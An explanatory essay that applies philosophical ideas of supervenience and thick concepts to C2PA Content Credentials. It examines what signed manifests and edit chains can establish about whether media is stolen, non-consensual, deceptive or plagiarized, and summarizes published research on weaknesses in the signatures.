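# Do Content Credentials record the facts that make media stolen, non-consensual, deceptive or plagiarized?

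## Properties that depend on history, and a test for records of them

Content Credentials are signed records that cameras, editing programs and publishers attach to media files under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A credential, called a "manifest" in the standard, can identify the device or program that made a file and list later edits. People who come across a picture often also want to know whether someone stole it, whether the person in it consented to it, whether it deceives viewers, and whether the credited author plagiarized it. All four depend on what happened to the file and on how it relates to particular people. Philosophers have studied properties of this kind since at least the 1950s, and their work helps specify what a record would have to contain.

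A magazine and an intruder have bit-for-bit identical copies of a photograph. The magazine paid the photographer for a licence and downloaded its copy, while the intruder took his by breaking into the photographer's online account. In the everyday sense, the intruder's copy is stolen and the magazine's is not, because of how each was obtained. No analysis of the files could reveal this difference, since every feature a program could measure, such as colour, resolution or file size, is the same in both.

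### Supervenience and the base

In philosophy, one set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". In its example, the arrangement of colours on a canvas supervenes on the canvas's microphysical make-up, because a forger who matched every particle would also match the colours and shapes. Being stolen does not supervene on a file's contents, since the two photographs have identical contents but only one is stolen.

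R. M. Hare is usually credited with bringing the idea into ethics. Franzén's *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* quotes in full a 1952 passage in which Hare imagines two pictures side by side in a gallery, one a replica of the other. A visitor may say that they are exactly alike except that one is signed, but saying that they are exactly alike except that one is good would puzzle everybody, because something else must make it good. Franzén points out that a signed picture also differs from an unsigned one in some underlying respect, since it has extra paint in the corner. But a speaker who knows what "signed" means knows which difference to look for, while on Hare's view knowing what "good" means is not enough to identify the difference.

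Later writers found Hare's version too weak. It applies only within one possible world, so it allows another world where a man descriptively exactly like St Francis was not good. The philosopher James Dreier, whom Franzén follows here, objected that this seems just as impossible, and that St Francis himself could not have been morally different without being different in some other way too. Strong supervenience rules out such differences: necessarily, if a thing has an evaluative property F, it has some underlying property G such that, necessarily, everything with G has F. The weak version drops the second "necessarily". The strong version is the relevant one for records, because someone who relies on a record wants to rule out things that could have happened to this very file, and comparing it with other existing files will not do that.

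Philosophers disagree about which facts count as the underlying ones. Tristram McPherson's *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched the first in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and all the consequences. McPherson considers general names for such facts ("natural", "non-ethical", "descriptive") and finds difficulties with each. Whatever such facts are called, hardly any of those in the example are features of the money.

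Supervenience also doesn't explain why two sets of properties vary together. As McPherson stresses, it means only that they do. Karen Bennett, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports wide agreement that it does not fully capture what philosophers mean by one thing determining another. According to Strandberg's *Particularism and Supervenience*, the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy distinguishes the "supervenience base" for an act's wrongness, which includes all of the act's non-moral features, from the "resultance base", which includes only those that make it wrong. Resultance is the relation that "because" expresses in "that was wrong because it was dishonest", an example from Dancy's earlier paper *On Moral Properties*.

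Strandberg finds Dancy's account of resultance uninformative because it relies on the words "make" and "because", which resultance ought to clarify. Strandberg instead proposes the smallest set of non-moral properties that guarantees the moral one. Dancy excludes background conditions from the set of properties that make an act wrong, while Strandberg allows them in. Both accounts list far fewer properties than a complete description of the act would.

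Only the shorter list could sensibly go into a record. A complete description of the intruder's download would never end, since it would include even irrelevant details such as the weather over the data centre. The copy is stolen because the photograph belonged to the photographer, the intruder copied it, and the photographer had not agreed. A form could have a box for each of these facts, which we call the base of the property. The complete description is still useful for checking a record, because it covers everything that could have been different without changing the record.

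### Properties with a past

The facts that make something stolen are mostly past events. Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, built a theory of justice on facts of this kind, holding that whether people are entitled to what they have depends on how they came to have it. A rival view uses what Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, calls current time-slice principles, which assess a distribution at a given moment. A guide to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) gives an example in which Smith steals a car from Brown and gives it to Jones. A snapshot taken afterwards would show Jones at the wheel whether Smith had stolen the car or bought it from Brown, but Jones is not entitled to the car if Smith stole it.

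You can use this contrast without accepting Nozick's politics. An egalitarian who thinks history has little bearing on the fair division of wealth can still agree that a snapshot of a car does not show whether it was stolen.

A photograph's pixels show its state at one moment, but a manifest lists past events, so the argument against pixel inspection doesn't apply to manifests. A manifest can fall short only by recording the wrong events, or by recording only someone's claim about the right ones.

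Forgery raises the same issue in the philosophy of art. In 1968 Nelson Goodman described a viewer looking at an original painting and a forgery who cannot see any difference between them, although laboratory tests have established which is which. Goodman argued that this knowledge makes an aesthetic difference to the viewer now, partly because it changes how the viewer ought to look. However, according to the International Lexicon of Aesthetics, there is a case for saying that a forger's painting in the style of Vermeer has the aesthetic values of that style, although many authors want judgements of art to consider the artist's identity and the work's history. This disagreement is about merit. Whichever side is right, a painting is a forgery because of who made it and what they passed it off as, and a description of its shapes and colours would not include those facts.

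Goodman's laboratory could examine differences in pigment and age between two canvases that look identical. Exact copies of a digital file have no such hidden differences, so evidence of their different histories has to come from somewhere else, possibly an attached record.

### Description and blame

Words like "stolen" may do more than describe. Someone who calls a copy stolen is reporting how it was obtained and, normally, also finding fault. Philosophers call concepts that both describe and evaluate "thick", in contrast with "thin" ones such as good and wrong. Brent Kyle's *Thick Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of murder. The claim that someone committed murder seems to be factual, but a person who says "murder" instead of "killing" also seems to be condemning the act.

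Philosophers disagree about how far the condemnation in words like "stolen" helps to determine what they apply to, and Pekka Väyrynen surveys the positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Philippa Foot argued that neutral facts can be enough. For example, anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must grant that it is rude. Hare replied that a person can accept the facts without adopting the attitude that comes with the word. John McDowell argued that an outsider with no grasp of a community's values could not predict how its members would apply such a word to new cases, which suggests that the values help to settle what the word covers. If Foot is right, a neutral statement of who owned a photograph and who agreed to part with it might be enough to establish that it was stolen. If McDowell is right, somebody also has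 to make judgments such as whether a whistleblower who copies an incriminating picture has stolen it. "Deceptive" is harder still, because some speakers apply it to anything that leads viewers to a false belief, others apply it only where someone meant to mislead, and few would use it to criticize a conjuror.

*Moral Notions* (Kovesi, 2004; first published in 1967) distinguishes the matter of a concept from its form. People murder with knives, with poison or by a push over a cliff, and no list of methods will ever be complete. These variable details are the matter of murder. Its form is whatever makes all of them murder, roughly the intentional killing of an innocent person for gain or satisfaction. Photographs can likewise be stolen through a guessed password, a borrowed drive or a screenshot. A log of file operations records the matter, and even a very detailed log may leave out what makes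 an operation a theft.

A record can be tested without settling any of this. Even if "stolen" is partly evaluative, two histories with all the same underlying facts cannot differ in whether anything in them is stolen, as long as the same evaluative standard is applied to both.

### The test

Let H be the set of histories that a file could have had, each one complete: who made the file, who owned it, who agreed to what, who copied it and where it went. For each history h in H, let m(h) be the manifest that h leaves on the file. Let P(h) be 1 if the property in question applies in h, and 0 if it does not. (Supervenience is what allows P to be a function of h at all. If two histories could be identical in every underlying respect and still differ in the property, h would not determine a value.) Then:

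The record fixes P if and only if, for all h and h' in H, m(h) = m(h') implies P(h) = P(h').

This is itself a supervenience claim, with the manifest in place of the underlying facts. It says that two files cannot differ in the property unless their manifests also differ. An ideal reader could then always work out from the manifest alone whether the property applied. If the condition fails, even an ideal reader cannot always tell, because files with the same manifest can differ in the property.

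A single counterexample refutes the claim that a manifest fixes a property. The counterexample is a same-record pair, which is two possible histories with the same manifest where the property applies in only one of them. Proving that the manifest fixes the property takes much more work, because one has to show that H contains no such pair.

A record can also determine whether media has a property without stating any of the facts that property depends on. Suppose a registry issued a certain code only after checking that the owner had agreed, and never made a mistake. The code alone would then establish that the owner agreed. But a record could contain two of the three facts that make a copy stolen and still not determine whether it was stolen, because the third could be true or false.

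The test's result depends on which histories count as possible. If H includes histories in which criminals have copied a camera maker's secret key, nearly every property has a same-record pair, and the test becomes too easy to fail. The informative pairs are those in which the devices work as designed and the cryptography is secure.

The test should hold one manifest fixed, including its hashes and times, and vary the rest of the history around it, as Dreier's remark about St Francis already suggests. Comparing photographs of different scenes would not work, because real manifests carry times and cryptographic hashes, which are long numbers computed from a file's contents and for practical purposes unique to them. Two such photographs will never have the same manifest, so m(h) = m(h') would never be true. The condition would then hold only because there were no cases to check, and the record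 would appear to fix every fact about the history. The useful question is whether this same manifest could have been on this same file if the owner had refused. Often the two histories need not differ until after the signing, when nothing that happens can alter the existing manifest, though someone may add a new one.

A record that does not fix a property may still give evidence about it, if it changes the probability of that property. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 100 copies of a news photograph is stolen, and that a manifest signed by a picture agency appears on 60% of the legitimate copies and 6% of the stolen ones. A copy with that manifest then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen. An editor might reasonably publish on that basis, but the manifest does not fix whether the copy is stolen, because some stolen copies also have it.

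At a minimum, a record can contain someone's statement that the property does or does not apply. For example, a manifest could have a field where the user types that the copyright holder has agreed to the use. The magazine can fill it in truthfully, and the intruder can type the same words. The manifest then shows that somebody entered the statement, but not that the agreement exists. The statement is evidence of an agreement only to the extent that licensees are more likely than intruders to enter it, which depends on whether anyone checks it and what a liar stands to lose.

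## What a Content Credential contains and what its signature vouches for

The introductory example in *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, is a photographer taking a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials. As it saves the JPEG file, the camera records some facts about itself and the picture, lists them, signs the list and stores everything in the file as a manifest. This is about as simple as a manifest can be, with one signer and no earlier files that the picture was made from.

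### The parts of a manifest

The camera puts each kind of fact in an assertion, a block of data labeled so that other programs can interpret it. One assertion describes the camera and its settings, and another is a thumbnail of the picture. An actions assertion has the entry "created", because since version 2.1 (September 2024) every standard manifest must record whether the program made a new file or opened an existing one. Another assertion contains a hash of the file, which connects the other assertions to this photograph.

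The hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest is part of the file and would have to contain a hash of itself. The camera therefore skips a stretch of bytes, called the exclusion range, and records its start and length. C2PA allows this range to hold only the manifest and ordinary metadata, such as the location tags that many cameras write into photographs. Changing a single pixel therefore still breaks the match. C2PA calls this kind of hash a hard binding. Soft bindings, such as invisible watermarks, can survive resizing and help people find a manifest that has been separated from its picture, but they do not show that the picture is unaltered.

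Next the camera writes the claim. It contains the name of the program that made it, an identifier for this version of the file, and the address and hash of every assertion. It may also have a "title", but this is only a name for the file and has nothing to do with legal title. The camera then signs the claim with a secret key. Let H be the hash function, x the file without the excluded bytes, a₁ to aₙ the assertions, and S the signer. Then:

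a₁ contains H(x)

c = (program, identifier, H(a₁), …, H(aₙ))

σ = Sign(S's key, c)

Altering the picture changes H(x), so it no longer matches a₁. If someone then changes a₁ to match, a₁ no longer matches the claim c, and changing c would invalidate the signature σ. Only someone with S's key can make a new signature that passes as S's.

The camera may also send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, a separate service that returns a signed statement of the time. Without this timestamp, the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate (the document that identifies the signing key's owner) expires.

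### What the standard assertions cover

Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, lists 22 standard types of assertion. Version 2.4 added one for AI disclosure in April. The main types are:

| Assertion | Contents |
|---|---|
| Actions | Operations on the file, such as creating or cropping it |
| Ingredient | An earlier file that went into this one |
| Metadata | Camera model, exposure, dates, location and similar details |
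| Thumbnail | A small copy of the picture |
| Hashes (several types) | The hard binding to the file |
| Soft binding | A watermark or fingerprint for finding the manifest again |
| Time-stamp, certificate status | When the signature existed, and whether its certificate was still good |
| Embedded data, cloud data, external reference | Extra material in the manifest or at a web address |
| Assertion metadata | The source, date or quality of another assertion |
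| AI disclosure | The AI model and the degree of human involvement |

None of these types is for recording whether the people in a picture consented, who legally owns it, or why anyone made or shared it.

The metadata assertion takes its fields from vocabularies that photographers and archivists already use, but C2PA admits only some of them and excludes several that bear on ownership and consent. From Dublin Core, a general cataloguing vocabulary, it takes seven fields, including date, format and language, but leaves out creator and rights. From PLUS, a vocabulary for picture licensing, it takes six, including the file name and date of first publication, but leaves out those for licensors and model releases. A camera cannot use the metadata assertion to record the photographer's name, though it can record details such as humidity and water depth.

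Software makers can define their own assertions, which may contain anything, and some standard assertions also have room for free text. One of C2PA's sample entries marks a file in which an editor has changed the subject's eyes throughout, and its description reads "made sure he looks like he was sleeping during the entire meeting". A manifest can therefore state the motive for an edit, but the standard doesn't require this, and a person who wants to deceive viewers has good reason to leave the description blank.

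The AI disclosure assertion can record how much human oversight the AI had, but not the person's motive. It supplements an older field, the digital source type, which marks material as the output of a trained model or as a mixture. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains that the assertion must give the type of AI model and may add its name, an identifier, the scientific domain of the content and a level of human oversight. A schema from Google (2026) lists three levels of oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated. Someone who checks an AI image for accuracy and someone who checks that it will fool people could both choose "human-validated".

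Developers can also attach the prompt that produced an image, which may be much better evidence of what its author wanted. Because prompts can contain personal data, C2PA advises developers to get the prompt author's consent before including one, but the sample entries for prompts have no field to record that consent.

### What version 2.0 took out

Manifests could once record more about people. In version 2.0 (January 2024), C2PA redefined "actor" to exclude humans and organizations, although the glossary of version 2.3 still counts a person using an editing program as one. C2PA removed the "actors" field from actions, so an entry such as "cropped" can no longer name the person who did the cropping. It also removed identified humans from assertion metadata and dropped the assertions for endorsements and for permission to use a file in AI training.

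A program can rate an assertion from 1 to 5 and attach a code for the reason. Version 2.0 also deprecated three of these codes, for an inaccurate location, a missing attribution and a "misattributed" work. Programs must no longer write them, but validators should still read them. The remaining codes cover faults inside the record, such as a thumbnail that doesn't match the picture or a list of edits with gaps. "Misattributed" was the closest term in the vocabulary to plagiarism, but it could only record a reviewer's opinion that the credit was wrong.

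One argument for these cuts is that a camera can measure its own exposure time but usually has no means of checking who is holding it. With the human entries gone, more of what remains is information a device can determine. The drawback is that whether a picture is stolen, non-consensual, deceptive or plagiarized depends largely on facts about people.

Some of the deleted material has moved to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate body that writes add-on assertions. CAWG's *Metadata Assertion* (2024) accepts any metadata field, so it could include the creator and rights fields that C2PA leaves out. CAWG assertions have also replaced the old ones on AI training, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*. CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) lets a person state whether others may use a file for data mining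 or to train AI models. It covers permission for those uses only, so someone could fill it in truthfully while posting a photograph of a woman who had refused to let anyone publish it.

### Whose statement it is

Version 2.0 also divided the claim's list of assertions into "created" and "gathered". C2PA attributes created assertions to the signer. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere in the workflow, and although the signature protects them from later changes, C2PA does not attribute them to the signer. Text that a person types in should be listed as gathered. Suppose the intruder from the earlier example uses an editing program to add a statement that the copyright holder has agreed. If the program lists the statement as gathered, its maker signs a claim that includes it without asserting that the copyright holder agreed.

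Cameras often write location coordinates into a photograph's traditional metadata, outside the manifest. Under C2PA, the signer isn't responsible for the accuracy of these coordinates, even if the hash covers them. But if the camera also copies them into a created metadata assertion, the signer is asserting that they are right. A viewer who sees only a map pin next to a "valid" label can't tell whether the signer vouches for the location.

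An optional data-source field can attribute an assertion to the signer, another program on the same device, a remote server or a human. For programs, it can show whether they ran in an ordinary operating system or in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the device can't easily interfere with. If the field is missing, readers are to treat the signer as the source. Before version 2.0, the field could also distinguish identified humans from anonymous ones, but C2PA has deprecated both values. The field can still show that a caption came from a person, but its standard values don't record who that person was or whether anyone knew their identity.

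### Trust lists and validation

Each manifest includes the signer's certificate so that others can tell whose signature it is. In the certificate, a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular holder. Validators, the programs that check manifests, keep lists of the authorities they accept. C2PA's own trust list is for authorities that certify hardware and software. Users may add other lists, and may keep a private "address book" of individual signers they trust. The address book must be empty when the validator ships.

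The photographer rarely holds the key. A draft of the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor whose hardware or software made the claim. S in the formula above is therefore normally a camera maker or a software company, which was not present when the photographer took the picture.

The main steps of validation are these:

1. Find the manifest, in the file or at an address that goes with it, and check that the claim has its required fields.
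2. Check the time-stamp, if there is one, and whether the signer's certificate was in force at that time. If there isn't, use today's date.
3. Trace the certificate back to an authority on a trust list, and check the signature.
4. Look for signs that the authority has revoked the certificate, as it should if someone steals the key.
5. Recompute the hash of each assertion and compare it with the one in the claim. Do the same kind of checks on the manifests of any ingredients.
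6. Recompute the hash of the file and compare it with the hard binding.

The validator then issues a set of codes for successes, failures and other information. A sample report in C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* lists five successes: the signature is genuine, its certificate was in date, two assertions match the claim, and the file matches its hash. It also lists two failures: the certificate doesn't lead to a trusted authority, and the list of actions doesn't begin with "created" or "opened". The file and its record are therefore intact, but there is no good reason to believe the name on the certificate. The standard codes cover many other faults in hashes, dates, formats and certificates, but none covers a false location or a misleading caption.

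### Statement and truth

Suppose that every check succeeds and that nobody has stolen a key. If p is the content of a created assertion, then:

valid manifest on x ⇒ S stated p about x

The validator recomputes the file's hash, so it can tell whether the signer's figure is right. For other statements, such as the location, the camera settings or the list of edits, it checks only that the statement is the one the signer signed, not that it is true.

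For example, a phone's location service gives coordinates in Lyon for a photograph, and the phone signs an assertion containing them. The photographer may have been in Lyon, or may have been in Geneva if the location service made a mistake. Both histories could produce the same manifest, so they are a same-record pair for the photographer's location. So a manifest can have a field for a fact, filled in and signed by a reputable company, and still not establish that fact.

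The signed statement can be good evidence all the same. How good depends on how much more often S makes the statement when it is true than when it is false:

odds of p afterwards = odds of p before × P(S states p | p) / P(S states p | not p)

A phone that rarely gets the city wrong has a high ratio for location. C2PA leaves this judgment to the consumer. Its trust model diagram shows the consumer outside the model, in dashed lines, using the signer's identity and other signals to decide whether the assertions are true.

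C2PA deliberately limited its checks. One of its guiding principles is that its specifications should not include judgments about whether a set of provenance data is "good" or "bad", only ways to check that the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. This would rule out an official verdict of "stolen", at least if the word is meant as a condemnation as well as a description. But it doesn't explain why the standard has no field for consent, since a copyright holder's refusal of permission on a certain day is a fact that could be recorded without a value judgment, just as a shutter speed is.

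C2PA also defines "authenticity" narrowly, to mean that certain facts about the content, such as its provenance data and hashes, "can be cryptographically verified as not having been tampered with". A staged photograph of a battle that never happened can meet this definition if its manifest is intact, even though people would probably call it a fake. A genuine family snapshot with no manifest does not meet it.

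In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) use "authenticity" in roughly its ordinary sense, to mean that content truthfully represents real events. They write that C2PA provides signals about a file's history but does not prove authenticity in that sense. They also complain that promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the system delivers.

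### Weaknesses in the signature itself

Most of the work by Golaszewski and colleagues concerns whether a valid manifest even establishes that S stated p about x. The team, from the firm Hacker Factor, the US National Security Agency and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. They modelled the exchanges mathematically and looked for ways an adversary could exploit them. Their full study covers version 2.2 of the specification, selected validators and an early version of C2PA's product certification programme. Their April 2026 summary extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

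According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA makes two security claims, that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and that they can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues add three goals they consider essential. The camera and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, validators with the same settings should agree with each other, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They conclude that the system achieves none of the five.

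A thief who copies a company's key can sign files in the company's name, and revoking the certificate is supposed to warn other people that this may have happened. But C2PA makes the online check for revocation optional, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal which file someone is looking at. It also tells signing programs not to use complete lists of revoked certificates, since these can be very large. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the lists protect privacy better than individual queries do, and that the security goals can't be met without checking. In one of their tests, more than six months after Nikon had revoked a camera's certificate, one certified validator accepted an AI image signed with it and another rejected the signature, but neither reported the revocation.

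Someone can replace a Content Credential's time-stamp after signing, because the time-stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. Validators will then display the new date without warning that it may not be the original. The date may matter more than anything else in a news photograph's record, since an old picture of a riot can mislead people badly if it seems to be from last night.

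Parts of the file can also change after signing. A certified Google phone put its location data in the exclusion range. The researchers altered that data, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. C2PA could fairly answer that it never attributed this kind of metadata to the signer, and its specification advises including metadata in the hash where possible. But few viewers will know that some locations are signed and others are not, and the validator's display did not show the difference.

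Some manifests fail validation even though nobody has tampered with the file. In the specification's introductory example, the photograph's manifest stays valid indefinitely, but this depends on a time-stamp. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

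The researchers found that certification relies largely on companies' own reports, and that certifiers don't examine the source code or how the product works. This helps explain how two certified validators could disagree about the same picture.

Engineers can fix most of these failures. Better revocation checks and a time-stamp tied to the signed data could make viewers much more confident about who stated what and when, but the phone in Geneva would still sign the coordinates of Lyon. According to the researchers, Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, while version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

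## Signed edit chains

When someone edits a signed photograph, its hash no longer matches the signed one. An editing program that supports Content Credentials therefore writes a new manifest for the new version and keeps the old manifest in the file. Later editors can do the same, which creates a chain of manifests. The newest describes the current file, and the others describe versions that the file no longer contains.

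### How a chain grows

Before adding anything, the program validates the file it is opening. It then copies the existing manifests and writes an ingredient assertion, which identifies the old file and contains a hash of its manifest and the validation results. Next, it lists the actions. The first entry is "opened", with a pointer to the ingredient, and further entries cover what the user did. Finally, the program hashes the finished file and signs a new claim.

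C2PA defines about 30 actions, plus a separate set for fonts. These are the main ones:

| Action | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Created | The file began here, as a capture, a blank page or the output of an AI model |
| Opened | The program started from an existing file |
| Placed, removed | Someone put another file into this one, or took it out |
| Cropped, trimmed | Someone cut away part of the picture, or the start or end of a recording |
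| Adjusted color, filtered | The tones or the general look changed |
| Enhanced | Noise reduction, sharpening and the like |
| Edited | A general entry for changes to the content |
| Transcoded, repackaged | The encoding or the container format changed |
| Published | Someone released the file to a wider audience |
| Unknown | Something happened, but the program can't specify what |

Companies can add their own actions, such as a particular blur filter. A "created" or "opened" action must come first in the list, but the order of the rest has no meaning. If cropping is listed before filtering, that doesn't show that the cropping happened first.

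An ingredient can have one of three relations to a file. With parentOf, the file is a new version of the ingredient, as when an editor opens a photograph and crops it. With componentOf, the ingredient is one part of the file, such as a picture in a collage. With inputTo, the ingredient went into a process, such as an AI model, that helped make or change the file. In one C2PA sample, the input is the prompt "pirate with bird on shoulder". A program that records a parent must also record an "opened" action, and one that records a component must record a "placed" action. All three relations are between files, and none covers whether the person who opened the parent had permission to use it.

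### Three manifests on one picture

A photographer takes a picture of a demonstration, x₁, with a camera that signs its files. A newspaper's picture editor crops it to x₂. A designer then inserts a portrait of a politician, which has its own manifest N, to make x₃. If H is the hash function, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the signers for the camera and the two programs, the chain looks like this:

M₁ = created; H(x₁); signed by S₁

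M₂ = opened (parentOf), cropped; H(M₁), H(x₂); signed by S₂

M₃ = opened (parentOf), placed (componentOf); H(M₂), H(N), H(x₃); signed by S₃

The links make the earlier manifests hard to replace. Even a thief with the camera's key could not swap in a new M₁ with a different date, because its hash would not match the one recorded in M₂. Each link also includes a separate hash of the earlier signature, so the link still works if an editor removes part of the earlier manifest in a way C2PA permits.

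The earlier pictures have less protection. The published file contains x₃ but not x₁ or x₂, so a viewer can't compare those two with their hashes, as C2PA's explainer points out. The picture editor's program compared x₁ with its hash when it opened the file, and the viewer has to rely on the result the program recorded. If the newspaper has kept x₁, though, anyone who sees it later can check that it is the file the camera signed. A thumbnail in M₁ may also show roughly what the crop removed.

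This chain shows that the picture began in a camera, that someone cropped it and that someone added a second picture. The entry for the second picture is "placed" whether the designer puts the politician in a frame in the corner or blends him into the crowd. The viewer has to look at the picture to find out which, and the chain still doesn't show whether the politician was at the demonstration.

Programs don't always pass on the whole chain. A user can tell the program not to copy earlier manifests, or a company can configure it that way. C2PA's white paper on AI labels also allows for programs that prune or summarize a branch of the history. Such a program can mark the ingredient as AI-generated, so that this fact is kept when the branch is removed. The white paper doesn't include a similar label for the branch's other contents.

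### What an entry can leave out

According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, most entries need only the name of the action. The time, the changed regions and the description are optional, and C2PA calls the time "non-trusted" because no outside authority confirms it. In the white paper's sample of a person editing an AI image, the entry consists of "edited", a time, the program's name and the source type "humanEdits", which means that people made the change with non-generative tools. The same entry would fit removing a speck of dust or replacing a face. A program that repeats an action with the same settings may record it once, and unless the program fills in another optional field, readers can't tell how many times it repeated the action.

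Under C2PA's guidance, programs should record more detail when generative AI makes a change, including the time, the software and a source type. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) promises audiences a precise account of when and how AI was involved. That may be realistic for AI edits if programs follow the guidance, but the same list of edits can be much vaguer about what a person did by hand.

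A program can set a flag called allActionsIncluded to true to state that its list describes every action on the file. If the flag is false or missing, validators should assume that there may have been others. Version 2.3 of the specification only recommends setting the flag. A comment in Google's *actions assertion.proto*, part of a code library that cites version 2.4, makes setting it a condition of conformance, but a program can meet the condition by setting it to false. Sometimes false is the only accurate value, for example when the user has applied another company's filter and the program doesn't know what the filter did.

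An accurate "true" can be very informative. C2PA's explainer describes a hypothetical law requiring advertisers to disclose any retouching of a body's size, shape or skin. Suppose the chain starts at a camera that does no retouching, and the only later entry in a complete list is "cropped". If the programs recorded their edits accurately, nobody retouched the body. Edit chains work best for a law like this, which depends on what someone did to the picture and not why. If the list contains "edited", the government would also need to know which regions changed, which the program may not have recorded.

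Since version 2.3, programs may put action lists among the gathered assertions, which C2PA does not attribute to the signer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's tools put everything except the hard binding there by default. The Initiative's guide advises developers to change this setting for the actions their program performs. If a developer doesn't, the signer does not vouch for the edits or for the flag that marks the list as complete.

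### Redaction

An old manifest can endanger people if it contains the coordinates of a photographer's home, or a thumbnail of someone whose face a later editor has blurred. C2PA therefore lets a program redact, or remove, assertions from an ingredient's manifest. The program must list the address of each removed assertion in the new claim. The address includes the assertion's type, so viewers can tell that a thumbnail or some metadata is missing. Redaction removes whole assertions, so an editor who wants to hide only the location has to remove all the metadata and add a shorter version, which then counts as the new signer's statement.

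Programs may redact most types of assertion, but not hard bindings or action lists. C2PA considers action lists essential to understanding a file's history, but they can still be removed indirectly. If a program redacts an ingredient assertion, and nothing else refers to that ingredient's manifest, the whole manifest must be removed, including its action list. In the example above, the designer's program could redact the ingredient assertion in M₂, and M₁ would then be removed too. Viewers could see that M₂ once named a parent, but not that the parent came from a camera.

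Redactions also carry over to new files. When a program imports two files that share an ancestor, and one has a full copy of the ancestor's manifest while the other has a redacted copy, the program keeps the redacted one. This helps protect privacy, because an unredacted copy could otherwise undo the redaction.

C2PA strongly recommends recording each redaction, such as the removal of a thumbnail from a manifest, as an action, and that entry must give a reason. The four standard reasons are personal information, invalid data, trade secrets and government confidentiality. Programs may also give a reason for any other action, such as removing a man from a photograph, but they don't have to, and C2PA has not yet defined any standard reasons for edits.

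### Edits that change the meaning

C2PA's glossary defines an "editorial transformation" as one that alters the intent or meaning of the content. In its list of actions, "edited" is classified as editorial, while "enhanced", "converted", "transcoded", "repackaged" and proportional resizing are described as non-editorial. Many other actions, including "cropped", are unclassified.

The definition is about an edit's effect, but the classification depends on the kind of operation, so an edit's classification may not match its effect. Cropping out a strip of sky usually doesn't change what a photograph means, but cropping out the police line in front of the demonstrators could change it greatly. Proportional resizing always counts as non-editorial, yet someone could shrink a picture of a contract until the small print is illegible. The white paper's sample of a file modified by generative AI uses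 the term "enhanced", but a generative model that sharpens a blurred number plate may produce the wrong digits, which could lead people to accuse the wrong driver.

Software could hardly do much better. Classifying a crop correctly would require information about how viewers would have interpreted the missing part. It would also require information about someone's intent, presumably the photographer's, since a picture has no intent of its own. In Kovesi's terms, the action names record the matter of an edit, and the glossary's definition is an attempt to describe its form.

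C2PA relies most on the distinction between editorial and non-editorial changes where it is least likely to mislead. If a list of actions contains only "published", "transcoded" and "repackaged", viewers may take the signer to assert that nobody made editorial changes between the ingredient and this file. Websites often re-encode pictures for small screens and slow connections, which seldom changes what people take them to mean. C2PA offers no such inference for an ordinary photo-desk edit with a crop and some darkening at the edges.

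### The sleeping man

An entry can include the motive for an edit, as in C2PA's sample about a man who "looks like he was sleeping". The sample describes a region of a video, and a program could attach it to an "edited" action. The time range is blank, which means the whole video, and the area is "set of eyeballs", identified using a published vocabulary of human anatomy. The motive is in a free-text field for describing the region. If the editor leaves that field empty, the entry shows only that someone changed the man's eyes throughout the video, which could also describe a red-eye correction. If the editor leaves out the region as well, the entry shows only that the video was "edited".

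Several of C2PA's other samples also include reasons in this field, such as that an editor removed pages because they were unnecessary, or that a redaction was made because of a freedom-of-information request. This suggests that people who describe their edits honestly will often mention their purpose without a special field for it. But nobody checks the descriptions. A colleague making a joke video for the man's retirement party might well write the same description as in the sample, while a rival who wants him dismissed could write "corrected lighting".

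### The blurred face

Hiding someone's identity can be the right thing to do. In C2PA's explainer, a human rights defender films police violence at a protest, and an organization removes information about the defender before the footage goes to court. Someone with a worse reason can follow the same steps in an editing program.

A video of a street fight shows a man standing in a doorway. In one possible history, he is a witness, and an editor blurs his face to protect him from the attackers. In another, he stabbed someone a minute before the recording began, and the editor blurs his face to hide him from the police. The original video, the blur and the time of the edit are the same in both histories, so the program writes the same manifest, with "opened", "edited", the time, its own name and "humanEdits", and truthfully marks the list of actions as complete. The two histories are a same-record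 pair for whether the edit protects a witness or hides an offender.

Recording more detail about the edit would not distinguish the two histories. If the program recorded the region, viewers would learn that the blur covers a face. If it recorded a custom "blur" action, they would learn what kind of edit it was, which they can probably see anyway. A description wouldn't help either, since the offender's friend can also type "face blurred to protect witness". Both editors may also want to redact the thumbnail in the camera's manifest, since it could show the man's face. Both can truthfully give the standard reason, that personal information is present.

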